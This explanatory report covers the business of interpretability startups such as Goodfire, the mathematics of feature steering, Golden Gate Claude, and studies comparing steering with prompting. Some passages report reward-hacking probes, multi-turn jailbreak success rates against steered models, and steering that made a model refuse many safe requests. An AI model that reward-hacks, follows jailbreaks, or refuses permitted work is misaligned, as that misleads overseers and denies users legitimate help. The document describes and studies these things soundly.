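# How interpretability startups make money from feature steering

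## Features, steering and what a startup can sell

Feature steering changes an AI model's output by altering the model's internal activity while it runs. The user picks a concept that the model represents internally, such as formality or sarcasm, and turns it up or down without changing the written instructions or the trained weights. The technique comes from interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and since 2024 a handful of startups have tried to make a business of it. The best known is Goodfire, a San Francisco company that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. These companies offer ways to make a model more pleasant to use or better at its job, as well as evidence about whether a model is safe. Each company's revenue is hard to establish because they are private and publish no accounts.

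### From neurons to features

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer passes the next a list of numbers, the vector h. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, h has 8,192 entries. Later layers compute only from these vectors, so the vectors must contain whatever the model has extracted from the text by that point.

A feature, in the sense that matters for these companies, is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept a person can name. Early interpretability work looked for concepts in single neurons, the units whose outputs make up the model's activation vectors. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, a term that the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reserves for neurons that fire on several unrelated concepts. This can happen in at least two ways.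 One is that the concepts' directions don't line up with individual neurons. If an activation vector had only two entries, and the model represented "car" along the direction (1, 1) and "cat" along (1, −1), the first neuron would respond to both cars and cats. The other is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. In two dimensions, adding a third concept causes serious interference. But 8,192 dimensions have room for far more than 8,192 nearly perpendicular directions, and the interference stays small as long as few of the concepts are active at once. In both cases, it makes more sense to look for directions than for single neurons.

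Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who earlier helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI, disputes this pessimism about neurons. In October 2026 he published a 26,000-word essay arguing that researchers had misread neurons that appear tangled. His example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cars and cats. Cammarata traced this response to a V shape common to the two, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the inner workings of top models at under 0.01%. A neuron from an early image model is weak evidence for a claim about today's language models. But the dispute matters less commercially than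 it seems to, because a neuron is also a direction (a 1 in one entry, zeros elsewhere), so the steering arithmetic below applies to it unchanged.

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rewrites h as a short list of active features. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* lists it among the field's current methods for breaking activity into representations of concepts. An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns h into a list of feature strengths, a:

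a = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

ĥ = W_d a + b_d

W_e and W_d are matrices of learned weights, and b_e and b_d are learned offsets. The list a is usually several times longer than h, with one entry per feature. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which lets most entries switch off completely. During training the SAE sees a very large number of vectors harvested from the model and adjusts its weights to make a quantity such as ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ a_i small. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises using a lot of feature activity to achieve it, and the number λ sets the trade between them. (Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only the strongest few features instead.)

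The decoder makes the result useful. Each column of W_d is a direction, d_f, belonging to one feature f, so the rebuilt vector is the offset b_d plus some amount of the direction for each of the few active features, such as 0.4 of one and 2.1 of another. Training doesn't name the features. Somebody, or more often another language model, has to read the passages that activate a feature most and write a label such as "sarcasm" or "requests for code". The label is a guess about what the direction does, and it can be wrong. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, counts misleading labels among the risks to Goodfire's business, since a customer who finds that adjusting a feature doesn't have the effect its label describes may stop trusting the other features.

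### Two ways to turn a feature up

Once a feature has a direction, steering is a single addition. The simplest form adds a fixed multiple α of the direction to the model's activity:

h' = h + αd_f

A positive α pushes the model toward the concept and a negative α pushes it away. The later layers carry on from h' as if they had received it in the ordinary way. The second form, clamping, sets the feature to a chosen value c however strong it was before:

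h' = h + (c − a_f)d_f

The formula follows from the decoder. Changing a_f to c while keeping everything else fixed changes the rebuilt vector ĥ by (c − a_f)d_f. The engineer adds that change to the original h instead of replacing h with the rebuilt vector, because ĥ is never a perfect copy and using it would lose whatever the SAE had missed.

Clamping a weakly active feature from a_f = 0.4 to c = 4 adds 3.6 d_f. With h = (1.0, 0.5) and d_f = (0.6, 0.8), the edit adds (2.16, 2.88) and gives h' = (3.16, 3.38). Adding with α = 3.6 would have the same effect at this token. But if the feature is already at 2.5 at the next token, clamping adds only 1.5 d_f, while the fixed addition adds 3.6 d_f again and takes the feature well past 4. Clamping to zero switches a feature off. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used clamping in 2024 to hold a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge far above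 its normal range.

Clamping feature f to 4 may not give it an activation of exactly 4 when the encoder runs again on h'. The new activation is 0.4 + 3.6(w_f · d_f), where w_f is the feature's own row of the encoder. This equals 4 only if w_f · d_f = 1, which training does not guarantee. The edit also affects other features. If feature g has an encoder row with w_g · d_f = 0.1, its input rises by 0.36, almost as much as f's original activation of 0.4. Because the directions overlap, strengthening one concept also changes others, in proportion to the size of the edit. Only tests of the model's output can show whether a customer would notice.

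Steering still has practical advantages. It takes one vector addition per token at each layer where it applies and leaves the model's weights unchanged. An operator can also switch it on for one user and off for the next while running a single copy of the model. The established methods for changing a model's behaviour are prompting, which is cheap but relies on trial and error, and fine-tuning, which requires further training on new examples. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) pitches interpretability as a way to need less of both.

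To read or edit h, a company needs access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents a closed model through an ordinary text interface doesn't have. A startup can therefore work only on open-weight models such as Llama, models its customers have trained themselves, or a big laboratory's models if the laboratory gives it access.

### One tool, three kinds of work

Startups can use the same access to h for three kinds of paid work. One is customization, which means making a model behave as a customer prefers in tone, persona, style or topic, whether or not others think that behavior is better. Contrary Research gives the example of a developer who wants replies that are 70% friendly, 50% concise and 80% professional. That mix is awkward to specify in a prompt but natural to express as settings on three features.

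Capability work makes a model more accurate, efficient or useful at its task. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the announcement of its 2026 funding round, reports that the company used interpretability to guide a language model's training and halved its hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). In this approach, the model's internal activity serves mainly as feedback. Trainers use it to detect unwanted behaviour and decide what the model should learn, so the customer gets a changed model that doesn't need steering.

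Safety assurance gives evidence about whether a model is safe, through audits, assessments or monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a monitor of this sort. Reward hacking is the habit some models pick up in training of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by cheating on the test. Goodfire's researchers found an internal signal that accompanies it and built probes to detect that signal as the model runs. A probe is a simple classifier that reads h to detect one property, often in the form

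p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a learned direction, b an offset, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as a probability. Compare this with one row of the SAE's encoder and the family resemblance is plain: both multiply h by a direction and add an offset. The difference lies in how they come by the direction. An SAE finds thousands at once without being told what to look for, whereas a probe gets its one direction from examples that somebody has labelled.

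A company that has built the tools to collect h from a large model can use them for any of the three jobs. A single feature can even serve all three. For example, a feature might track whether a medical chatbot is unsure of its answer. A hospital might increase it to make the chatbot's tone more cautious. A developer might use it in training to teach the model to look things up when it is unsure. An auditor might record how often it is active while the chatbot sounds certain.

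This makes it easy to misclassify a sale. Reducing hallucinations improves safety in a broad sense, and sellers have good reason to describe it that way, but a customer who pays for a more accurate model has bought capability work. A customer who pays for safety assurance should get evidence about the model, which may be unwelcome, and the model itself may not change. Steering can produce either evidence or a changed model. Contrary Research describes users of Goodfire's tools steering a model toward harmful behaviour to find its weak points (red-teaming), and also raising the features linked to refusal so that the model does less harm. Red-teaming produces a finding about the model, while raising the refusal features changes how the model behaves, and someone would still have to test whether the changed model is safe.

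### Ways of charging

An interpretability company has roughly four ways to turn this into income.

- It can charge per token, running the model on its own servers and billing for the text that passes through, as Goodfire did with Ember, its first platform. Income then rises with use, and so does the bill for computing.
- It can sell a platform licence, under which the customer's own staff use the tools. Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* set out an arrangement of this type for Silico, the company's later platform: an order form specifies the software, support and services that each customer gets.
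- It can take on a research contract, in which its scientists work on one customer's model. Goodfire was looking for "a few select design partners" in February 2026. The scarce input is researchers' time, so this sort of work can command a high price but is hard to multiply.
- It can charge an assessment fee for examining a model and reporting on it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside organizations assessing its models from within the company. A place on that list shows that Goodfire does such work, which is a separate matter from what, if anything, it earns by it.

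Startups can charge the same way for different kinds of work. A customer paying by the token may be adjusting a persona or auditing a model for leaks of personal data. The four ways of charging can also overlap, since a platform licence may include enough expert help to be effectively a research contract.

### Goodfire's money

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024. Ho and Balsam came from RippleMatch, a recruiting startup that Ho had founded and where Balsam was the first engineer. McGrath had been a senior research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and had started its mechanistic interpretability team. In a December 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, which Contrary Research quotes, Ho had already argued that "for-profit organizations could potentially scale far more quickly than a non-profit", and that startups working on short-term safety problems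 would be well placed to tackle the long-term ones. Goodfire is now one of the better tests of whether commercial demand leads from the first kind of problem to the second.

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit. Its stated purpose is to advance humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems. This structure lets directors put that purpose ahead of a profitable sale, but does not require them to turn down customization work. The company still depends on investors and customers as much as any other startup.

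Goodfire has raised three rounds of funding. Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $7 million seed round in August 2024, and Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round in April 2025, with Anthropic taking part. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* gives no valuation. Contrary Research puts it at $200 million, but its profile dates Goodfire's first partnerships to before 2024, when the company did not exist, so the figure is best treated as a good secondary estimate. In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in a round led by B Capital. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported the same figures. If Contrary Research is right, Goodfire's valuation rose more than sixfold in under ten months. OpenAI has since explored acquiring the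 company for upwards of $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

The three funding rounds total $207 million, none of which is revenue. Goodfire has published no audited revenue, and no reliable estimate has appeared in its announcements or in press coverage. *Goodfire*, a company profile on an aggregator site, lists revenue of "$150M" and presents this as proof of strong demand. The same page reports the $150 million funding round, so a person or program most likely copied that sum into the wrong field. The figure is also implausible for a company that had been selling by the token. At $1.90 per million tokens, the higher of the Ember prices that Contrary Research lists, Goodfire would have to sell about 79 trillion tokens to earn $150 million.

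The public record contains prices, products, terms of sale and the names of partners, but each of these supports less than it seems to. A listed price shows what Goodfire hoped to charge, but not how many customers paid it. A partner may be a paying customer, a research collaborator or both. In its February 2026 announcement, Goodfire names the Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners but does not state which, if any, paid for the work.

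## Golden Gate Claude and later tests of steering

In May 2024, a month before Goodfire was founded, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with one feature turned far up. The company called it Golden Gate Claude, and it brought almost every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was online for only a day, but people who sell or study steering still use it to explain the technique. Several research groups have since measured how much steering damages a model and whether a written instruction works just as well.

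### The bridge feature

The demonstration grew out of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), published on 21 May 2024, which describes training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Eight months earlier, Anthropic's researchers had made the method work on a tiny one-layer transformer, but many people doubted that it would work on a model of commercial size. The team trained three SAEs on activity from the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the SAEs' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original activity. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

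One feature in the largest SAE, number 31,164,353, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on passages that mention the bridge, and it also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. It responded more weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that calling it the bridge feature is misleading, because by Anthropic's own automated scoring the median passage that activates it is irrelevant to the bridge. This objection matters less for a demonstration that holds the feature at an extreme than for a product, because a customer who wants to steer gently may be working in the range where the label is least accurate.

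According to the summary *Scaling Monosemanticity: Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, the researchers tested whether the feature influenced behaviour by clamping it to ten times its highest value in the training data. The model began to describe itself as the bridge.

### A day in public

Later the same week, Anthropic put an altered Claude 3 Sonnet on its website, behind a small bridge logo. If a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". *Golden Gate Claude* (Willison, 2024) records its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, which included a box of Golden Gate Bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater,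 and had a step that required a hot air balloon or a helicopter. A notice on the page warned users not to expect reasonable responses.

The recipe is funny, but it is also a failure, because the model strayed from the task instead of giving Willison a good recipe with a bridge in it.

Anthropic presented the demonstration as a way to show what its interpretability work could do. It called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activity, and stressed that it had not asked the model to play a part, added a system prompt (standing instructions an operator places before a conversation) or fine-tuned the model. It suggested that the same technique could help make models safer by adjusting features linked to dangerous code, crime or deception. The announcement did not include a price or a plan for a product.

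Users came up with the product ideas themselves. The LessWrong post *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* collects many of their reactions. One user found that the model misread questions and wanted a slider to set the steering strength. Another thought a tutor infectiously obsessed with the student's chosen subject would be an excellent way to learn. The post also describes possible dials for brevity and humour, and game characters built from features. Davidad, an AI safety researcher, expected steering to become as important as system prompts within a few years.

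Specialists were less enthusiastic. Two weeks before the paper appeared, Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, predicted that it would not show SAEs beating existing tools at any practical task. He later judged all ten of his predictions correct. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thought much of the excitement came from people who had not seen steering before. He considered the Anthropic result "a difference in degree not kind".

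### What the demonstration influenced

In a talk presenting Goodfire's Ember platform, Mark Bissell, an applied researcher at the company, cited Golden Gate Claude as a famous example of steering, according to Strad's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. He then gave a more practical example, turning up a feature for sensitive information so that a model would guard private data.

This is good evidence that the demonstration helped Goodfire explain steering to potential customers, but much weaker evidence that it gave the founders their idea. Eric Ho had argued for commercial safety startups in December 2023, five months before Golden Gate Claude was released, and researchers had already been steering language models for years. The sliders that users wanted in May 2024 resemble the controls that Goodfire later sold, but Goodfire could easily have come up with them independently.

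Golden Gate Claude's influence on research is easier to document. O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and the nonprofit EleutherAI studied whether steering could stop a model from producing harmful text, and their conference poster opens with the line "Remember Golden Gate Claude?" Anthropic's researchers also used the demo as the starting point for a more careful study. Both groups measured the side effects of steering.

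### Side effects

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* reported tests of 29 features related to social bias and political opinion. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths from −20 to 20 and checked its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and on a set of biomedical questions. Accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range, and the limits were about the same for all 29 features.

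*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example in which researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse while they raised a feature for awareness of gender bias. At a strength of 0, the model offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it wrote "she" and added a comment about the history of the profession. At 12, it rambled about men in elementary teaching and never completed the sentence.

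Even inside the safe range, features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Moving the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. Anthropic's explanation is that a label describes the text that activates a feature, which may not match the feature's effect on the output.

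Some features do work as a customer would hope. At a strength of 5, a feature for presenting multiple perspectives reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. But Anthropic found this out by running evaluations, and a company selling thousands of features would have to evaluate each one it wanted to guarantee.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) tested steering as a way to control when a model refuses requests, which companies might well pay for. The researchers used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. They asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, listed the features that were active while it refused, and tested those features one by one. The best, feature 22373, made the model refuse more when they clamped it to a high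 value. The table compares two clamp values with no intervention and with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
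| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering stopped far more unsafe requests than the system prompt did. At the higher setting, the model also refused two-thirds of the safe requests, and its MMLU score fell closer to the 25% expected from guessing than to its normal level. The researchers checked for refusals on the exam questions and found none. The model was getting more answers wrong and had developed a strong bias toward option C.

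They then raised a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety, and accuracy fell too. In one answer the steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B had a similar but milder effect. Refusals of unsafe requests rose from 60% to 80%, while GSM8K accuracy fell from 79% to 61%. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of steering, whatever the feature. Anthropic's edit was "surgical" in that it changed one direction in one layer, but its effects were not as narrow.

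### Steering against a written instruction

A buyer could accept some side effects from steering if no other method worked. In January 2025, a Stanford team compared steering with the alternatives in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). They took lists of 500 concepts from existing SAEs for two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and tried to make the models include each concept in their answers to ordinary requests. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on one set of requests and scored it on another.

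Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, based on whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the request and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For example, an answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0. The pretzel recipe would presumably have scored well on the concept but badly overall.

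Averaged over both models, prompting scored 0.894, and three kinds of fine-tuning scored 0.741, 0.676 and 0.615. Steering with SAE features scored 0.165. A much simpler steering method scored 0.239. It averages the model's activity over examples that contain the concept, subtracts the average over examples that don't, and steers along the difference. The best steering method, which the team designed itself, learned its direction from labelled examples and scored 0.543.

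Prompting also gained the most from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to almost 1.1 on Gemma-2-9B, while the score for SAE steering barely changed. If that trend continues, prompting, which is free, will improve each time a customer switches to a larger model.

AxBench put SAEs at a disadvantage by using automatically generated concept labels, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' low score. But customers of a steering service would choose features by such labels, so the disadvantage is realistic.

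A separate attempt to repeat Anthropic's demonstration used the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge and Llama 3.1 8B instead of Claude, and ran into the same problem. At a steering strength of 8, the model said it was a large metal structure when asked who it was. At 11, it answered the same question with repetitive gibberish. But when asked for business ideas, it showed no visible effect of steering at 8 and mentioned the tower only at 11, so no single strength suited both requests. Across 400 requests, graded with a method like AxBench's, the model scored 1.67 out of 2 when a system prompt told it to mention the tower and 0.44 when it was steered.

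Clamping the feature worked better than adding a fixed amount, and penalising repeated words made the text more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once was hardly better than steering one. Anthropic had clamped the Golden Gate feature at ten times its highest recorded activation. The Eiffel Tower feature's highest was 4.77, so the equivalent would be nearly 48, yet the Llama model almost always broke down above 20. Claude 3 Sonnet may have stayed coherent under stronger steering because it was a much larger model, or because Anthropic picked an unusually good feature.

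### Newer methods

Researchers have since narrowed the gap between steering and prompting, and closed it in some tests. The improvement has come mostly from learning better directions, and much less from SAEs.

The best case for SAEs is *Steering LLMs?* by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark, which partly rebuts AxBench. They replaced the automatic labels with topic tags that users had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They matched features to tags, kept the 50 best matches for each forum and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Steering then performed about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute and had scored 0.615 in AxBench, but worse than prompting. The selection matters commercially because Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the concepts for which they had found a good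 feature, while a customer arrives with a concept already in mind. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

*HyperSteer* (2025) trained a second network to produce a steering vector from an instruction and the user's request. The paper reports results close to those of prompting on AxBench, but only for instructions used in training.

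The largest step came from studying what a prompt does inside the model. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, who work at Nokia Bell Labs, compared a model's activity with and without an instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed the activity a great deal at some tokens and barely at all at others. Ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore trained a replacement that sets the force token by token:

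h' = h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · z

Here z is the direction of the push, α is its overall strength, and the middle term works like a probe whose output sets how hard to push. The best version of the method steers at every layer of the model. The table compares its AxBench scores for layer 20 with those of earlier methods on the same concepts.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature steering | 0.151 | 0.191 |
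| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Best steering method in AxBench | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Token-by-token steering at all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Steering did better here, though only narrowly on the larger model. It also matched or beat prompting at giving three models a personality trait without making them less coherent. On Qwen2.5-7B, the trait score rose from 71.6 to 83.9. The traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which few customers would want. Steering did less well on instructions about format, such as how many sections an answer should have. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting achieved 85.7% accuracy on these instructions, compared with 71.9% for the best steering method.

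Companies hoping to sell this method as a replacement for prompts face a limitation, because it learns from answers that already show the desired quality. In the personality and format tests, the researchers got those answers by prompting the model. A customer would first need a prompt that works at least some of the time.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, October 2026) describes a different method that needs no further training. It takes the difference between a concept's average activity and the average over several concepts, then removes the directions along which the other concepts vary more. This addresses side effects caused by unbalanced examples. If most examples of cheerful writing are about sport, a simple average will push the model toward sport as well as cheerfulness. When the researchers deliberately skewed their examples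 toward one topic, the uncorrected method's score fell by 46% and the corrected method's fell by 12%.

On Gemma-2-9B, the corrected method beat a short prompt at expressing personality traits (82.4 against 70.4 out of 100) and emotions (89.4 against 76.7). On a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness, the method raised the model's score from 79.5 to 92.2, while the prompt lowered it to 71.9. Prompting still led on AxBench, by 1.03 to 0.84. The prompt in these tests was a stock sentence with the concept's name filled in, so a buyer who worded it more carefully might close part of the gap.

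*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, a benchmark from March 2026, helps explain the mixed record. It tested personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Steering could match or beat prompting when the target was broad, but it fell well behind as the target became more specific, and prompting did better overall.

At the end of 2026, a good prompt is still the safer choice for most specific requests, and steering with SAE features, the technique behind Golden Gate Claude, performs much worse. Steering with directions learned from examples can work better than a prompt for broad qualities such as mood, personality and truthfulness. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the models most businesses now use. Nobody has published a comparable test on a leading model of 2026.

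### Why pay when a prompt is free?

These results make steering harder to sell. A customer who wants a chatbot to be brief, formal or cheerful can ask for that in the prompt. The instruction works on both closed and open models, and any employee can read and change it. The model has to process it every time, but this costs little. At $1.90 per million tokens, the higher Ember price, sending a 100-token instruction a million times costs $190. A steering company, by contrast, has to train an SAE, label its features and test the settings before it makes its first sale.

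In the talk that Strad summarised, Bissell answered that prompting is less convenient than it looks. Developers end up playing "whack-a-mole", where fixing one bad output causes another. The complaint is fair, but Anthropic's experiments suggest that it also applies to steering. When Durmus compared the two methods, prompts about abortion changed the model's answers about immigration, much as steering with the abortion feature had. The appendix contains no general conclusion about which method works better.

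Finer control is a more promising selling point. Prompts are an imprecise way to control the strength of an effect. In the same experiments, a prompt that described the model as generally opposed to abortion produced anti-abortion answers 83% of the time, while one that described it as strongly opposed produced them only 68% of the time. A numerical setting should be easier to adjust than wording, and in the refusal study higher clamp values did consistently produce more refusals. But the useful range is narrow, and the effects can change abruptly. Raising the refusal feature from 10 to 12 increased the model's refusals of unsafe requests by about 5 percentage points and lowered its MMLU score by 23 points. The Eiffel Tower experiment showed that the right setting can also depend on the question. A startup can therefore sell fine control only if it has already found the safe range for each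 feature.

O'Brien and colleagues proposed limiting the damage they had found by steering only when necessary. A classifier could check each request and turn on the refusal feature only for doubtful ones, so safe requests would avoid the side effects. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't give steering an advantage over prompts, because software can add a prompt conditionally too. Goodfire showed this in Bissell's talk. Ember detected when a feature for beverages became active and then inserted an instruction to advertise Coca-Cola, so the valuable part of that product is the detector.

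AxBench supports this. It tested how well different methods recognise a concept in text, and probes, which read a model's internal activity, scored about 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Asking a language model scored slightly lower, at 0.93. Probes can therefore compete well with prompting at detecting concepts, even where steering a model through its internal activity does not compete well with prompting it.

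Security sounds like the strongest argument for steering over prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte note that a prompt is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker slips in text that overrides the operator's instructions. A user can't delete a steering vector by typing, but a determined user may still be able to outweigh it, because the user's words also influence the model's activity. O'Brien and colleagues tested something close to this with Crescendo, an attack that leads a model toward a forbidden answer over several turns. The attack succeeded 56% of the time on the ordinary model, 33% with the refusal feature set to 12 and 29% with the system prompt. Steering did much better than the system prompt on Molotov cocktail requests, where it cut the success rate to 45% while the system prompt left it at 97%, but much worse on requests for malware. Steering had a clear lead against single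 adversarial requests, but it also made the model refuse many safe ones. A buyer could reasonably use steering as an extra layer of defence, but these results don't support selling it as a substitute for the system prompt.

Steering has no clear advantage over prompting in long conversations either. Xenos and colleagues found that their method kept the text fluent and the concept present over 20 turns, while other steering methods drifted, but by the end it only matched a system prompt.

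Steering has a better commercial case when combined with prompting. On the format instructions where steering alone had done worse than prompting, Heyman and Vandeputte found that adding steering to the prompt raised accuracy from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3 Mini and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B, though the text became slightly less coherent in both cases. A company whose product depends on a model following its format might pay for that improvement. Companies might also pay for truthfulness, since steering improved it in Gemma-2-9B and asking for it in the prompt did not. These buyers would be paying for capability work. Personality and tone, the uses that Golden Gate Claude brought to mind, are the easiest to request in a prompt.

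Even these customers can try the published methods themselves if they have an open model and a few dozen good examples of what they want. Heyman and Vandeputte have released their code, and the method of Xenos and colleagues needs only a standard matrix calculation. A startup can still charge for running the system and for knowing which settings are safe, but it can't charge much for just the ability to turn a concept up.

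## Ember as a pay-per-token steering service

Goodfire opened Ember to the public on 23 December 2024, seven months after Golden Gate Claude. Developers could build their own steered models and pay for them by the token. The service ran two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, on servers that Goodfire managed. Developers' programs connected to it over the internet through an API. Goodfire called it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model.

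### Building a steered model

A developer began by creating a variant, Goodfire's word for a base model plus a list of edits to its features. Goodfire's *Quickstart* does this in one line of code. The list starts empty, so a new variant behaves like ordinary Llama.

Developers then had to find features worth editing, and Ember had three tools for this. One, Auto Steer, took a short description of the desired behaviour and returned a set of features with their strengths already chosen. Another, Search, compared a phrase with the features' labels. *Advanced Functionality*, Goodfire's tutorial for an earlier version that ran on Llama 3 8B, shows the results for "talk like a pirate". The top three features were about pirates, the fourth was for mentions of rum, and the fifth was for the model's turn to speak while playing an expert. Because Search could only match labels, developers still had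 to test each feature to see its effect.

For contrastive search, the developer supplied two sets of example conversations, with each conversation in one set paired with one in the other. In Goodfire's sample code, a user asks how the assistant is, and the assistant replies politely in one set and in pirate talk in the other. Ember returned the features that best distinguished the two sets, five for each set by default. Because replies can differ in length or punctuation as well as in pirate talk, the developer could also re-rank the results by their closeness to a word such as "pirate".

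The earlier version had two modes for setting a feature's strength. Pinning was the same as clamping, and nudging, the default, biased the model toward the feature. Nudging probably worked much like adding a fixed amount, although Goodfire described it as amplifying a feature where it is already present. In the tutorial, a nudge of 0.6 on a pirate feature turns the answer to a plain greeting into "Ahoy matey!", and the greeting presumably contains very little related to pirates that could be amplified.

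Choosing a steering strength was harder than the code makes it look, because stronger steering could make the model's answers less accurate. For *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, published on launch day, Goodfire asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a pirate feature. At 0.4 a little pirate speech appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 the model got the galaxy's size wrong. At 1 many facts were wrong and some quantities were in nautical units such as knots, and at 1.4 every factual claim was false.

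Claude, which Goodfire used to grade the answers for coherence and pirate style, still gave high marks at 1.4. Goodfire pointed this out itself and suggested asking the grader to check facts as well. The problem extends beyond the pirate example because the company relied largely on language models to test its steering at scale. If Goodfire tuned Auto Steer against the same sort of grade, a developer who accepted the automatic settings could have ended up with a fluent, in-character assistant that got facts wrong.

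Ember also let developers make steering conditional. In the tutorial, a rule turns on a pirate feature at 0.5 whenever a whale feature rises above 0.1. The model then answers a question about squids normally but opens its answer about whales with "Whales, matey!" A condition could also stop the model mid-answer. The *Quickstart* makes the model funny whenever it talks like a pirate, then adds a rule that ends the answer if the pirate features go above 0.75. The developer's program can catch that interruption and do something else, such as look up information and start again. For developers who didn't know which feature to watch, a tool called AutoConditional wrote the condition from a description.

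Finally, the developer called the variant through Ember's API, which accepted requests in the same format as OpenAI's. A team that already used OpenAI's software library only had to change the web address and attach the list of edits as an extra field. This made Ember easy to try but also easy to leave, since the same code would work with any other host that used the format, though without the edits.

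### What Goodfire advertised

Goodfire addressed the launch announcement mainly to AI researchers. The title referred to interpretability for "frontier model alignment", and Goodfire invited researchers to use Ember to speed up alignment work. The company named three early users: Rakuten, a Japanese internet company; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Haize Labs, which attacks models to find their weak points. Goodfire said it was especially excited about using Ember to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

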